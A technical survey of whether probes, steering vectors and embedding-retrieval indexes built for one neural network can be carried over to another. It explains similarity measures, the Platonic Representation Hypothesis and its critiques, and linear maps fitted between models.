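# Whether probes, steering vectors and retrieval tools built for one AI model can work on others

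## What the tools do, and why they cannot simply be copied between models

Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, search engines and image recognition, work on vectors, which are ordered lists of usually several hundred to several thousand numbers. A network turns a sentence or a picture into vectors, transforms them in many steps, and computes its output from the result. Researchers can also work on the vectors directly. They can check one for signs that a statement is false, add another vector to it so that the model answers differently, or compare it with millions of stored vectors to find documents on the same subject.

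Each of these tools is built for one model, and models go out of date quickly. If tools carried over, a company could change its search model without reprocessing its whole archive, and a safety team could keep a detector built from thousands of labelled examples. But someone who stole a database of vectors from an unknown model could also read them with tools made for a familiar one. How far tools can carry over depends on what separately trained models have in common, and researchers disagree about that.

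### Two kinds of vector, three kinds of tool

An embedding is a single vector that a model outputs to represent a whole text or image. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. An activation is a vector inside a model while it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in successive stages called layers. Each token has one activation at each layer, so a text of 100 tokens passing through 32 layers produces 3,200 activations, whereas an embedding model would output one vector for the whole text. In today's language models, an activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever each layer up to that point has added to it.

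A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from an activation or embedding h. It is usually a direction w. Its score is the dot product w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, and a high score means the concept is probably present. Building a probe requires labelled examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive, and recorded each model's activation at the last token. The average activation for the positive reviews minus the average for the negative ones gives a first candidate for w. A better probe also gives less weight to directions in which reviews with the same label vary widely.

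A steering vector v changes a model's behaviour by replacing h with h + a·v, where the number a sets the strength. The model then continues computing from the altered activation. To test steering on sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker gave their models the opening words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering raised the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible". The best direction for reading a concept is not necessarily the best one for changing it. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the plain difference of averages for truthfulness barely distinguished true answers from false ones, yet adding it moved the model towards the true answers. Evidence that probes transfer between models is therefore not enough to show that steering vectors do.

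In practice, a retrieval tool is an index of vectors that one embedding model has computed for a collection of items. Retrieval ranks each stored vector x by its cosine similarity to the query's vector q, which is cos(q, x) = q·x / (‖q‖‖x‖), where ‖q‖ is the length of q. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A query is useful only if its vector is comparable with the stored ones.

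### Why copying fails

The most obvious obstacle is that different models' vectors can have different numbers of entries. The embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) output vectors with 512, 768 or 2,560 entries, and the dot product of a 768-entry vector and a 2,560-entry vector is undefined.

Having the same number of entries in both models' vectors would not help much, because nothing in training ties the fifth entry, for example, to the same meaning in every model. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows why with a line of algebra. Suppose a layer produces activations X and the next layer multiplies them by weights W. Replacing X with XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W leaves the network's output unchanged, because XA·A⁻¹W = XW. Two networks can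 therefore compute the same function with very different activations.

A two-dimensional example shows how this affects a tool. If model B's space is model A's rotated by 90 degrees, a point (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B, and a text at (1, 0) in A sits at (0, 1) in B. The probe w = (1, 0) gives the text a score of 1 in A. The same probe copied into B gives 1·0 + 0·1 = 0, so a detector that relied on it would miss the concept. Rotating the probe by the same 90 degrees, to (0, 1), brings the score back to 1.

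The similarities within each space are unchanged. Take another text at (0.6, 0.8) in A, and therefore at (−0.8, 0.6) in B. Its cosine with the first text is 0.6 in both models, and a search that stays within either model returns the same ranking. But if the index holds A's vectors and B supplies the query vector for the first text, (0, 1), the cosine is 0 with that same text and 0.8 with the other one, so the wrong text ranks first. A copied steering vector also fails, because adding (1, 0) in B lowers whatever A represents on its second axis and leaves the intended concept unchanged.

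Real embedding models behave much like this. As a baseline, Jha and colleagues took one model's vector for a text and, without changing it, searched for the same text among 8,192 vectors from another model. Guessing would put the right text at about rank 4,096 on average. For models built from different pretrained networks, the average rank was between roughly 4,080 and 4,210, and the cosine between the two vectors for the same text was close to 0. All of these models' vectors had 768 entries, so a difference in length cannot explain the failure. But three of the models shared a pretrained network, BERT, and searches between those three found the right text almost without error. The cosines were only 0.38 to 0.68, which was enough because the wrong candidates scored lower. Presumably the shared starting point had kept the models' axes roughly aligned. A successful test on two models with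 the same pretrained network is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

Steering vectors are also hard to transfer because activations differ greatly in size between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a typical length of about 10 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, about 40 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and about 40,000 in Gemma. A steering vector of length 1 is therefore a tenth as long as a typical activation in Llama but negligible in Gemma. Setting the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length did not fully solve the problem. The fraction that suited Llama and Qwen disturbed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about a hundred times as much as theirs, so Sadeghi and Becker cut it to a tenth for Gemma.

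Layers do not correspond between models either. Llama and Qwen have 32 layers and Gemma has 48, and there is no rule for finding which layers do the same work. Sadeghi and Becker matched layers by relative depth, taking layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with language models across all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. This is a reasonable way to search, but the best of many pairs will look better than a typical one.

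The choice of layer matters more for some tools than for others. In Llama, truthfulness probes built at different layers from about a third of the way up performed almost equally well, but steering vectors built in the same way had a strong effect at layer 10 and almost none at layer 28. Token position also matters. When Sadeghi and Becker applied probes fitted at the last token to every token and kept the highest score, performance on truthfulness dropped noticeably in all three models. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the end of a text is one of the few positions certain to match across models.

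### How two spaces can be related

Turning the probe by 90 degrees worked because the relation between A and B was so simple. Other relations are possible, and each limits what a tool can do more than the one before.

- The spaces are identical. A tool copies over unchanged.
- They are equal up to a rotation, which keeps all lengths and angles (mirror images included). One rotation, once somebody has found it, carries probes, steering vectors and stored embeddings alike.
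- They are equal up to a linear map, a matrix that may also stretch and shear. All the tools still carry over, but probes and steering vectors need different rules.
- A nonlinear map relates them. One can translate vectors one at a time and then search or probe among the translations, but a steering vector no longer has a single counterpart.
- They are alike only in who is near whom. A search for close matches can still give similar results in both, while a direction in one space need not correspond to any direction in the other.

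A linear map can change steering vectors and probes differently. Suppose B doubles A's first axis, so that (x, y) becomes (2x, y). A push of (1, 1) in A moves the corresponding point in B by (2, 1), so the translated steering vector is (2, 1). A probe (1, 1) scores x + y in A. To give the same score in B, it has to become (½, 1), because B's first entry is already doubled. Treating the probe like a steering vector and using (2, 1) would give 4x + y. In general, a steering vector goes through the map from A to B, and a probe goes through the transpose of the map from B to A. The two rules give the same answer for a rotation, which is why the 90-degree example could ignore the difference.

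A steering vector has no fixed translation under a nonlinear map. Adding the same v to two activations in A may move their counterparts in B in different directions, depending on where the activations started. A probe can still be used, but each of B's activations must first be translated back into A's space and scored there. Jha and colleagues use a nonlinear map, a small neural network, to translate embeddings.

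Kornblith and colleagues' algebra allows any invertible matrix, but they single out rotations because, they argue, training does not treat all matrices alike. If the random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, whereas stretching them changes it. They also trained two networks of the same design on the same images from different random starts, and the directions in which the activations varied most were similar. On this argument, the relative scale of different directions is learned in training and is not arbitrary. That is a good reason to expect something close to a rotation between two runs of one design, but a weaker reason to expect it between models that differ in architecture and training data, where people most want to transfer tools.

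### Measuring how alike two spaces are

Most comparisons avoid the problem of axes by never comparing entries at all. They compare relations between items. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from a table K of the dot products between every pair of items in model A, after subtracting the average vector, and a matching table L for model B. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

with the sums running over all pairs. It amounts to the cosine between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and runs from 0 to 1. Both models must process the same items, but their vectors may have different numbers of entries.

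If A places four items at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and B turns them by 90 degrees, the tables are the same and CKA is 1. If B instead stretches the first axis tenfold, CKA is 404 / √(8 × 40,004), or 0.71. If B sets the second coordinate to zero, the last two items land on the same point and CKA is 4 / √(8 × 4), again 0.71. A linear map would transfer every probe perfectly in the stretched case, but in the flattened case no probe on B can tell the last two items apart. Because a middling CKA is compatible with either case, the score is poor evidence about whether any particular tool will transfer.

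Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that ignores every invertible linear map, and therefore all stretching, cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. With 768 entries per vector and only 500 texts, a linear map can match almost any set of vectors to any other. A linear map that fits well on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that two representations are related.

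The mutual nearest-neighbour score drops most of the table and keeps only the close relations. For each item i, list its k nearest neighbours in A, S_A(i), and in B, S_B(i). The score is the average over all items of

|S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k,

the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If k is 2 and an item's neighbours are {p, q} in A and {q, r} in B, that item contributes ½. The order of the neighbours does not count. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours among 1,000 images in their comparison of vision models, where unrelated models would score about 0.01 by luck. A low-looking score can thus be well above chance.

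The two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose A places three pairs of near-duplicate texts along a line at about −10, 0 and 10, and B keeps each pair together but swaps the first two, placing them at about 0, −10 and 10. With k = 1, every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1, but CKA is only about 0.25. Huh and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend towards agreement between models, and they switched to nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That seems right for finding near-duplicates, but a probe has to put widely different texts on the correct side of one dividing line. In the example, a line that separates the first pair from the other two in A separates the second pair in B.

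### Measuring whether a tool works

Likeness scores are indirect evidence that a tool will transfer. The direct test is to use the tool on the new model. For probes, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive examples score 3 and 1 and two negative ones score 2 and 0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Because only the order of the scores matters, adding a constant to all of them doesn't change AUROC. This is convenient for comparing models, but it slightly overstates how well a transferred probe would work in practice, because a deployed probe also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and the old threshold may be wrong for the new model.

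An AUROC of 0.90 on the target model, the one that receives the tool, could be excellent or disappointing, depending on how well the same concept can be read there at all. The fair comparison is with a native tool, one of the same kind built directly on the target. Sadeghi and Becker divide the transferred tool's AUROC by the native tool's, after subtracting 0.5 from both so that guessing counts as zero. If the native probe reaches 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40 / 0.46, or 87%, of the native performance. They caution that AUROC changes little near the top of its scale, so a probe can lose a third of the separation between the two classes and still keep about 85% on this measure.

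For steering, the corresponding ratio is the change in behaviour produced by the transferred vector divided by the change produced by a native one. Steering more strongly usually increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at strengths that cause the same average disturbance to the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. For matching texts across two embedding models, Jha and colleagues report how often the correct match ranks first and its average rank.

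### Where opinions divide

Three views of what models share lead to different expectations about these tests. The most ambitious, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, is that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues describe a space by its table of dot products, so two fully converged models would differ only by a rotation. However, their main measure, a neighbour score, tests for a much looser similarity. A more practical view is that a linear map fitted between two given models is enough for tools to carry over, whether or not models are converging. The sceptical view is that models share only part of their structure, perhaps which items are near each other, and that tools that depend on the rest will fail.

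The views differ on how simple the map between two models' spaces can be, whether agreement between the spaces grows as models become larger and more capable, and whether it extends to unrelated items or stops at close neighbours. The disagreement that matters most for privacy is whether finding the map requires paired examples (inputs that both models have processed) or can be done with only unlabelled vectors.

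## The view that models are converging on one shared space

Huh and colleagues expect neural networks to converge on a shared model of reality even when they differ in training data, objective and modality (the kind of input, such as text or images). They named the idea after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, with training data as the shadows. A photograph of a beach and a sentence about it come from the same beach, so networks that model photographs or sentences well should end up with similar models of which things exist and which occur together.

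Other researchers had already suggested that all successful networks represent the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues added the explanation that the networks are all modelling the same reality. This matters for moving tools between models because, if the explanation is right, the next generation of models should have similar representations too. If the similarity instead comes from developers copying each other's data and methods, a change of method could end it.

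### Three reasons to expect convergence

The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ears, fur or typical backgrounds. If it also has to count the animals, guess their age and describe where they are, most of those shortcuts stop working. Huh and colleagues treat every training example as a further constraint, and they regard predicting the next word of arbitrary text as a very large collection of tasks. This is a good argument that capable models will hold much of the same information, but a weaker argument that they will arrange it in the same way, because networks with very different activations can compute the same function, however many tasks it covers.

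Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Two large networks can both reach it even if their architectures differ, whereas two small ones may be unable to express it and so learn different approximations. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did.

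But a larger model can also fit the same data in more ways, which ought to push models apart. Proponents of convergence reply that training favours simple solutions. Developers often add penalties for large weights, and networks seem to prefer simple fits even without them. Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference grows with size, so that large models settle on a smaller range of solutions in practice.

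Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies abstract machines that take in actions, update a hidden state and output observations, as a stand-in for a network's model of its environment. A machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs only two states but could use four, so machines that behave identically can differ in structure. For some behaviours, two machines can differ so much that there is no map between their states, even an approximate one. But if the states are vectors and the updates are linear, the smallest machine for a given behaviour is unique up to an invertible linear map. Cifuentes proves that, when this machine is finite, slightly different behaviours lead to only slightly different smallest machines. The simplicity argument therefore works if training finds something close to the smallest machine. Cifuentes knows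 of no experiment that has found these minimal linear machines inside a modern network.

### What the shared representation would be

Huh and colleagues offer one concrete candidate for the endpoint, a table that records how much more often things occur together than chance would produce. The entry for a and b is their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together in time. If beaches and seas each make up a tenth of all observations, and a twentieth of nearby pairs consist of a beach and then a sea, the entry is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. For unrelated things it is 0.

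The argument concerns contrastive learners, which are networks trained to judge whether two observations occurred close together or were drawn independently. The best judgement depends on the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b), so the best score is the logarithm of that ratio, called the pointwise mutual information (PMI), plus a constant. The network computes its score as the dot product of its vectors for the two observations, f(a)·f(b), so training pushes these dot products towards the PMI values, up to that constant.

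If each event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and the event can be recovered from either, then two images occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. The PMI tables for images and text are then identical, and the dot products that the two networks learn are the same up to a constant. As a small check, Huh and colleagues built representations of colours from how often the colours occur together in images, and compared them with those of language models. Both roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception.

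The derivation assumes that every observation determines the event that produced it, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data violate this assumption. The derivation also does not cover next-token prediction, which is the main way today's chatbots learn.

### The experiment with images and captions

The best-known evidence is a comparison of vision models with language models that had not been trained on images. Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models, then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score, counting each picture and its caption as one item. They also measured how well each language model predicted four million tokens of web text.

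Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the relation was close to a straight line. Language models with greater similarity to vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Similarity was highest with CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, but it dropped after further training on image classification alone, so special-purpose training can undo some of the similarity.

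The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, so the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. That is far above the chance level of about 0.01, but far below what one shared space would produce. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models agree more about close neighbours as they become more capable, but it gives little evidence of how high that agreement will rise.

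### The strong version

In their Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Jha and colleagues conjecture that networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge to a universal space. They conjecture that this convergence makes it possible to learn to translate between the networks' vectors without any paired examples.

The shapes of two models' collections of vectors can be enough to find the map between them. Suppose model A places recipes, football reports and contracts in three clumps, at distances 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and model B's vectors also form three clumps at those distances. The clump where the sides of length 3 and 4 meet must have the same subject in both models, and we can match the two without any text that both models have processed. If the three distances were equal and the clumps looked alike, six different matchings would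 fit equally well. Translation without paired texts therefore requires the two shapes to be similar, and irregular enough that only one matching fits well.

In other respects the strong version requires less than the original. It covers only models that share a modality and training objective, has no condition on model size, and allows the translation to be nonlinear. Its support comes from vec2vec, Jha and colleagues' method for translating text embeddings without paired examples. Success with vec2vec would show that two spaces have nearly the same shape, but not why. Models trained on similar web text might share a shape whether or not it reflects reality.

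### A theorem, and what it assumes

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer a proof for one family of networks. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that should receive similar vectors. A second part of the objective keeps the vectors spread out, since otherwise the network could give every input the same one. The theorem says that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same embedding up to a rotation, under these assumptions:

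- The world has finitely many states, and every observation determines its state.
- Positive pairs link the same states equally often in every modality.
- Each network reaches the true optimum of its objective, with unlimited data.
- That optimum is unique apart from rotations.

The proof rewrites each network's objective in terms of states, which is possible because every observation determines its state. The rewritten objective doesn't depend on the modality, so it is the same for all the networks. If it has only one solution up to rotation, they all learn that solution.

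Nearly all the difficulty lies in the last assumption. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for objectives that force the embedding to have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions, provided that the pattern of positive pairs meets a further condition. For example, suppose there are four equally likely states and the embedding has one dimension. If positive pairs link state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, the only optimal embeddings are (1, 1, −1, −1) and its mirror image. But if both members of every pair come from the same state, no pair links different states, so (1, −1, 1, −1) is also optimal, and no rotation turns (1, 1, −1, −1) into it.

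Li (2026) makes this objection in general form in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. Balestriero and LeCun describe good positive pairs as two observations of one scene. If a scene is a single state, the uniqueness assumption can't hold unless the embedding has nearly as many dimensions as the world has states. Their theorem as formally stated avoids this problem because it allows pairs that link different states, but it then depends on a condition that nobody has verified for real data.

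The objection seems right, and it applies to Balestriero and LeCun's experiments. One experiment uses 29,000 photographs, and each positive pair consists of two captions of the same photograph. If no pair links different photographs, the objective has a vast number of equally good solutions, so any agreement between networks must have another source, presumably the networks' own tendency to give similar captions similar vectors. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that training on finite data relies on such tendencies, and that none of their experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly.

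Their networks use a different spreading rule, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and they assume uniqueness for this rule without proving it. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs cases where the assumption fails. The simplest has two scenes with two observations each. A network that ignores everything except the scene can output only two values, which match a bell curve poorly. Giving the two observations of a scene different values adds a penalty, but the improved match more than offsets it, and the total loss falls from at least 0.418 to below 0.369. The optimal networks therefore keep details unrelated to the scene, and there are several optima that are not rotations of one another. Xu's cases show that the assumption can fail, but not that it fails badly in practice, because they use particular settings and the proof guarantees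 only a tiny misalignment in the largest case.

Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction, the part of the theory that matters most for today's chatbots, has the form of a JEPA whose positive pairs are the beginning of a document and its continuation. The two share the author's wording and style as well as the subject, so the network should devote part of its space to wording, and no image model can match that part. Even at its optimum, next-token prediction determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map, so on this account a rotation probably won't be enough to transfer tools between language models.

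### Whether scale brings models together

Balestriero and LeCun agree with Huh and colleagues that models can converge but disagree about what drives it. They trained a text network with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images, teaching it to represent different descriptions of the same image similarly. On the Wikipedia captions, its neighbour score with DINOv2, a vision model, was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The same network trained on the same texts to predict the next token scored 0.111. Training on paired descriptions had reached that score with 42 times fewer samples.

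Language models' scores rise slowly with size. Qwen2.5 scored 0.118 with 7 billion parameters and 0.154 with ten times as many. Adding data alone can have very little effect. When the positive pairs were two damaged copies of one text, the score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the data grew from 0.4 million to 51 million images.

The comparison with large language models is less fair than it looks, because the network indirectly received some knowledge of how images and language correspond. An image captioner generated most of its training texts, and the captioner's vision component had learned from images paired with text. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's texts with paraphrases made from text alone, the score in a smaller run dropped from 0.107 to 0.060. One of the four training runs of the large version reached only 0.121. The comparison with next-token prediction on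 identical texts is fairer, and it suggests that the training objective matters at least as much as scale.

The same networks also provide evidence on the strong hypothesis. Balestriero and LeCun used a method by Schnaus and co-authors to look for the rotation between image and caption representations without any matched pairs. With the network trained on different descriptions of the same image, the method ranked the right caption first for about 16% of images on one dataset, compared with 0.1% by chance, though results varied widely between runs. With networks trained on the same texts by next-token prediction, it did so for at most 0.3% of images. So translation without pairs can work even across modalities, but so far its success depends heavily on how the models were trained.

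A test on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, adds little support for the idea that scale drives convergence. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of the same design on top of seven vision models, in five simulated tasks such as steering through a maze. Over ten passes through the training data, predictors built on two other transformer-based vision models grew more similar to a reference predictor built on DINOv2, while one built on ResNet, an older type of network, stayed dissimilar. Similarity did not rise steadily with further training, up to fifty passes. Of the four sizes of DINOv2 tested, the smallest planned best in the maze, so size was a poor guide to competence. Similarity was also partly independent of how well a model planned. These results fit convergence among models of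 related design better than convergence of all capable models.

### What the view predicts for tools

If two spaces differ only by a rotation, moving a tool from one to the other takes little data. Balestriero and LeCun show that, in their idealised setting, as many paired examples as the embedding has dimensions are enough to determine the rotation, provided the examples point in sufficiently different directions. For embeddings with 768 dimensions, that means 768 texts. Developers could then build their tools once in a reference space: a probe for each concept, a dictionary (a long list of directions, each tied to a concept), and an index of documents. Each new model would need only its own rotation into that space. If the strong hypothesis also holds, developers would not need the paired texts.

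Transfer should also improve as models get better. A probe moved between two large models should keep more of the performance of a probe trained directly on the target model than one moved between two small models, and differences in architecture should matter less and less. Agreement between models should eventually extend from close neighbours to unrelated items, which probes require. It would count against the view if transfer stayed equally poor as models improved, or worked only within one model family.

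Balestriero and LeCun tested a tool that comes close to this. They trained a caption writer on text embeddings alone, then gave it image embeddings through a map fitted to 30,000 pairs from the photo collection Flickr. On Flickr images, an unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation, scoring 0.53 against 0.50 on a standard measure of agreement with human captions. On images from a different collection, the rotation scored 0.80, the linear map 0.64 and a small neural network 0.59. The rotation would be expected to generalise better if the spaces are related by a rotation. But it also has less freedom to adapt to the quirks of its examples, so it might generalise better even if the true relation were only roughly a rotation. The match was rough in these experiments, where an image and its caption had an average cosine of only about 0.3 after the rotation.

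Huh and colleagues concede several limits to convergence, and tools should fail to carry over where these limits apply. Some information exists in only one modality. A picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so a vision model has no representation of that idea for a probe to detect. They suggest that two models' representations can match only as far as their inputs share information, and in a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the match between language and vision models. Models built for narrow purposes, such as predicting protein structures or keeping a car in its lane, may use shortcuts that no general model shares. Huh and colleagues had not yet seen the same convergence in robotics. They also accept that some of the similarity between models may come from researchers' shared preferences and hardware.

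The view gives less guidance about concepts related to a model's own behavior. Its three reasons and its PMI argument are about facts of the world, such as which things occur together. Whether a chatbot refuses a request depends largely on its developer's choices, and when two developers choose differently, there is no shared reality for their models to converge on. A probe for "this text is about the sea" should therefore be among the easiest tools to transfer, and a steering vector for refusal among the hardest.

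## The view that a fitted linear map is enough

A developer who wants to move a probe between two models needs a map between their spaces, and can fit one by running the same texts through both. On this view, a linear map is accurate enough for tools to carry over, even if models do not all converge. Each pair of models may need its own map, and the maps need not improve as models grow.

If the maps were exact, this view would be close to the Platonic one. Maps from A to B and from B to C combine into a map from A to C, so any model's space could serve as the shared one. The practical view is weaker because the maps can be approximate and may exist for only some pairs of models.

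### The hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, state the view for two models that have the same tokenizer (the rule for splitting text into tokens) and learned from the same data. Their hypothesis is that there are a layer in the source model S, a layer in the target model T, a matrix M and a constant vector b such that

h_T(x) ≈ M h_S(x) + b

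for every text x from a collection with the same coverage as the training data. A single M and b must work for all these texts. Bello and colleagues deliberately leave open how close the approximation has to be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute as it stands. In practice, the test is whether tools still work after the map has moved them.

The two conditions usually hold for different sizes of one model family, such as the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. They do not hold across families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so a map that works across families is evidence for a broader claim than the hypothesis.

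Bello and colleagues explain the linear relation by a shared set of features. They assume that the training data determine a full description u(x) of each text, which is the sum of the vectors of all the features present in it. Each model has too few dimensions for all of u(x) and keeps a linear projection of it, P_S u(x) in the source model and P_T u(x) in the target. The map from source to target undoes P_S as far as possible and then applies P_T. Both steps are linear, so the combined map is too.

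However, P_S cannot always be undone. Suppose the full description has three entries (a, b, c), the source keeps (a, b) and the target keeps (b, c). No linear map can recover c from a and b unless c varies with them in the data. The explanation therefore gives an exact map only if the target keeps nothing that the source has dropped. That is unlikely when the target is the larger model, the case that most interests Bello and colleagues.

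Bello and colleagues also offer a check on real models, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds a model's activations from only a few of them at a time. The researchers took lists of 16,384 directions for the two Gemma-2 models and fitted a linear map from the larger model's list to the smaller one's. The remaining error had a total size of about 114, much less than the error for random matrices of the same shape.

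This is probably not evidence of a linear relation. If each direction has length 1, as is customary, the smaller model's list has a total size of √16,384 = 128. The larger model's directions have 3,584 entries, which give the fit enough free coefficients to reduce the error to about √(16,384 − 3,584) = 113 even if the two lists were unrelated. The random matrices may have left larger errors simply because their entries were larger. But the check isn't evidence against the hypothesis either, because the fit pairs directions by their position in the lists, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained autoencoders to list their features in the same order.

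Stitching is a more direct test. It runs a text through the early layers of one model, maps the activation into a second model's space, and lets the second model finish the computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using affine maps between two models of different sizes from the same family. They measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

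| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Starts in smaller, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

For GPT-2, the combined model that starts in the smaller network predicts almost exactly as well as the smaller network alone, so the map loses very little that matters for prediction. For Gemma, the combined model that starts in the smaller network has a loss 0.76 higher than that network alone, so it typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that the smaller network does. Yet mapping the smaller Gemma's activations into the larger model's space and straight back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. The mapping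 evidently preserves the information, but in a form that the larger model cannot fully use.

### What theory guarantees

Language models learn to predict the next token by minimising this loss, which is also called cross-entropy. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for models of a common form, the predictions determine the last layer's activations up to an invertible linear map. In these models, the probability of a next token y after a text x is

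p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the activation after the last layer, g(y) is a learned vector for the token y, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens y′. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, and so do many image classifiers, with classes in place of tokens.

The proof compares two candidate tokens, y₁ and y₂. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

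log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

If models A and B give every token the same probability after every text, the left side is the same for both, so the right side must be too:

(g_B(y₁) − g_B(y₂))·f_B(x) = (g_A(y₁) − g_A(y₂))·f_A(x).

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If f(x) has m entries, take m pairs and write the difference vectors for A as the columns of a matrix L_A, and those for B as the columns of L_B. Together, the equations say that L_Bᵀ f_B(x) = L_Aᵀ f_A(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose. If both matrices are invertible, then

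f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹ L_Aᵀ f_A(x).

The matrix that multiplies f_A(x) depends only on the token vectors, not on the text, so the same linear map works for every text.

Roeder and colleagues use the term "diversity condition" for the requirement that such invertible matrices exist. The condition requires at least m + 1 candidates. A language model with a few thousand dimensions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has enough, but a classifier with 64 dimensions and ten classes does not.

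Showing that the linear map is a rotation would require further assumptions. The token vectors g(y) can undo any invertible linear change to the activations f(x), by the same algebra that Kornblith and colleagues use, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. If models turn out to be related by something close to a rotation, the loss cannot explain why.

The theorem is much weaker than Bello and colleagues' hypothesis. It assumes that the two models make identical predictions and that their activations have the same number of entries, but a larger model usually predicts better and its activations usually have more entries. The proof also does not bound the error when the predictions are only similar. Most importantly, the theorem covers only the last layer, while developers usually probe and steer in the middle layers.

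Experiments by Roeder and colleagues suggest that the linear relation extends beyond the theorem's assumptions but is weaker in earlier layers. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using SVCCA, which keeps the directions in which each model's activations vary most and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate across models. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers they tested. In small networks trained to match the two halves of an image, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and network size. An approximately linear relation is therefore plausible for the middle layers of good models, but it has to be tested for each pair.

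### Fitting the map

To fit a map, one collects the activations h_A and h_B of both models on the same texts and subtracts each model's average. Ridge regression then chooses the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A‖² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The solution is

M = C (G + αI)⁻¹, with C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ and G = Σ h_A h_Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The constant b is B's average activation minus M times A's. The penalty α keeps the entries of M small. It is needed because a map from the smaller Gemma-2 to the larger one has 2,304 × 3,584 entries, more than eight million, and could otherwise fit accidents of the sample. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts derived from Wikipedia sentences and chose α by testing on 3,200 others.

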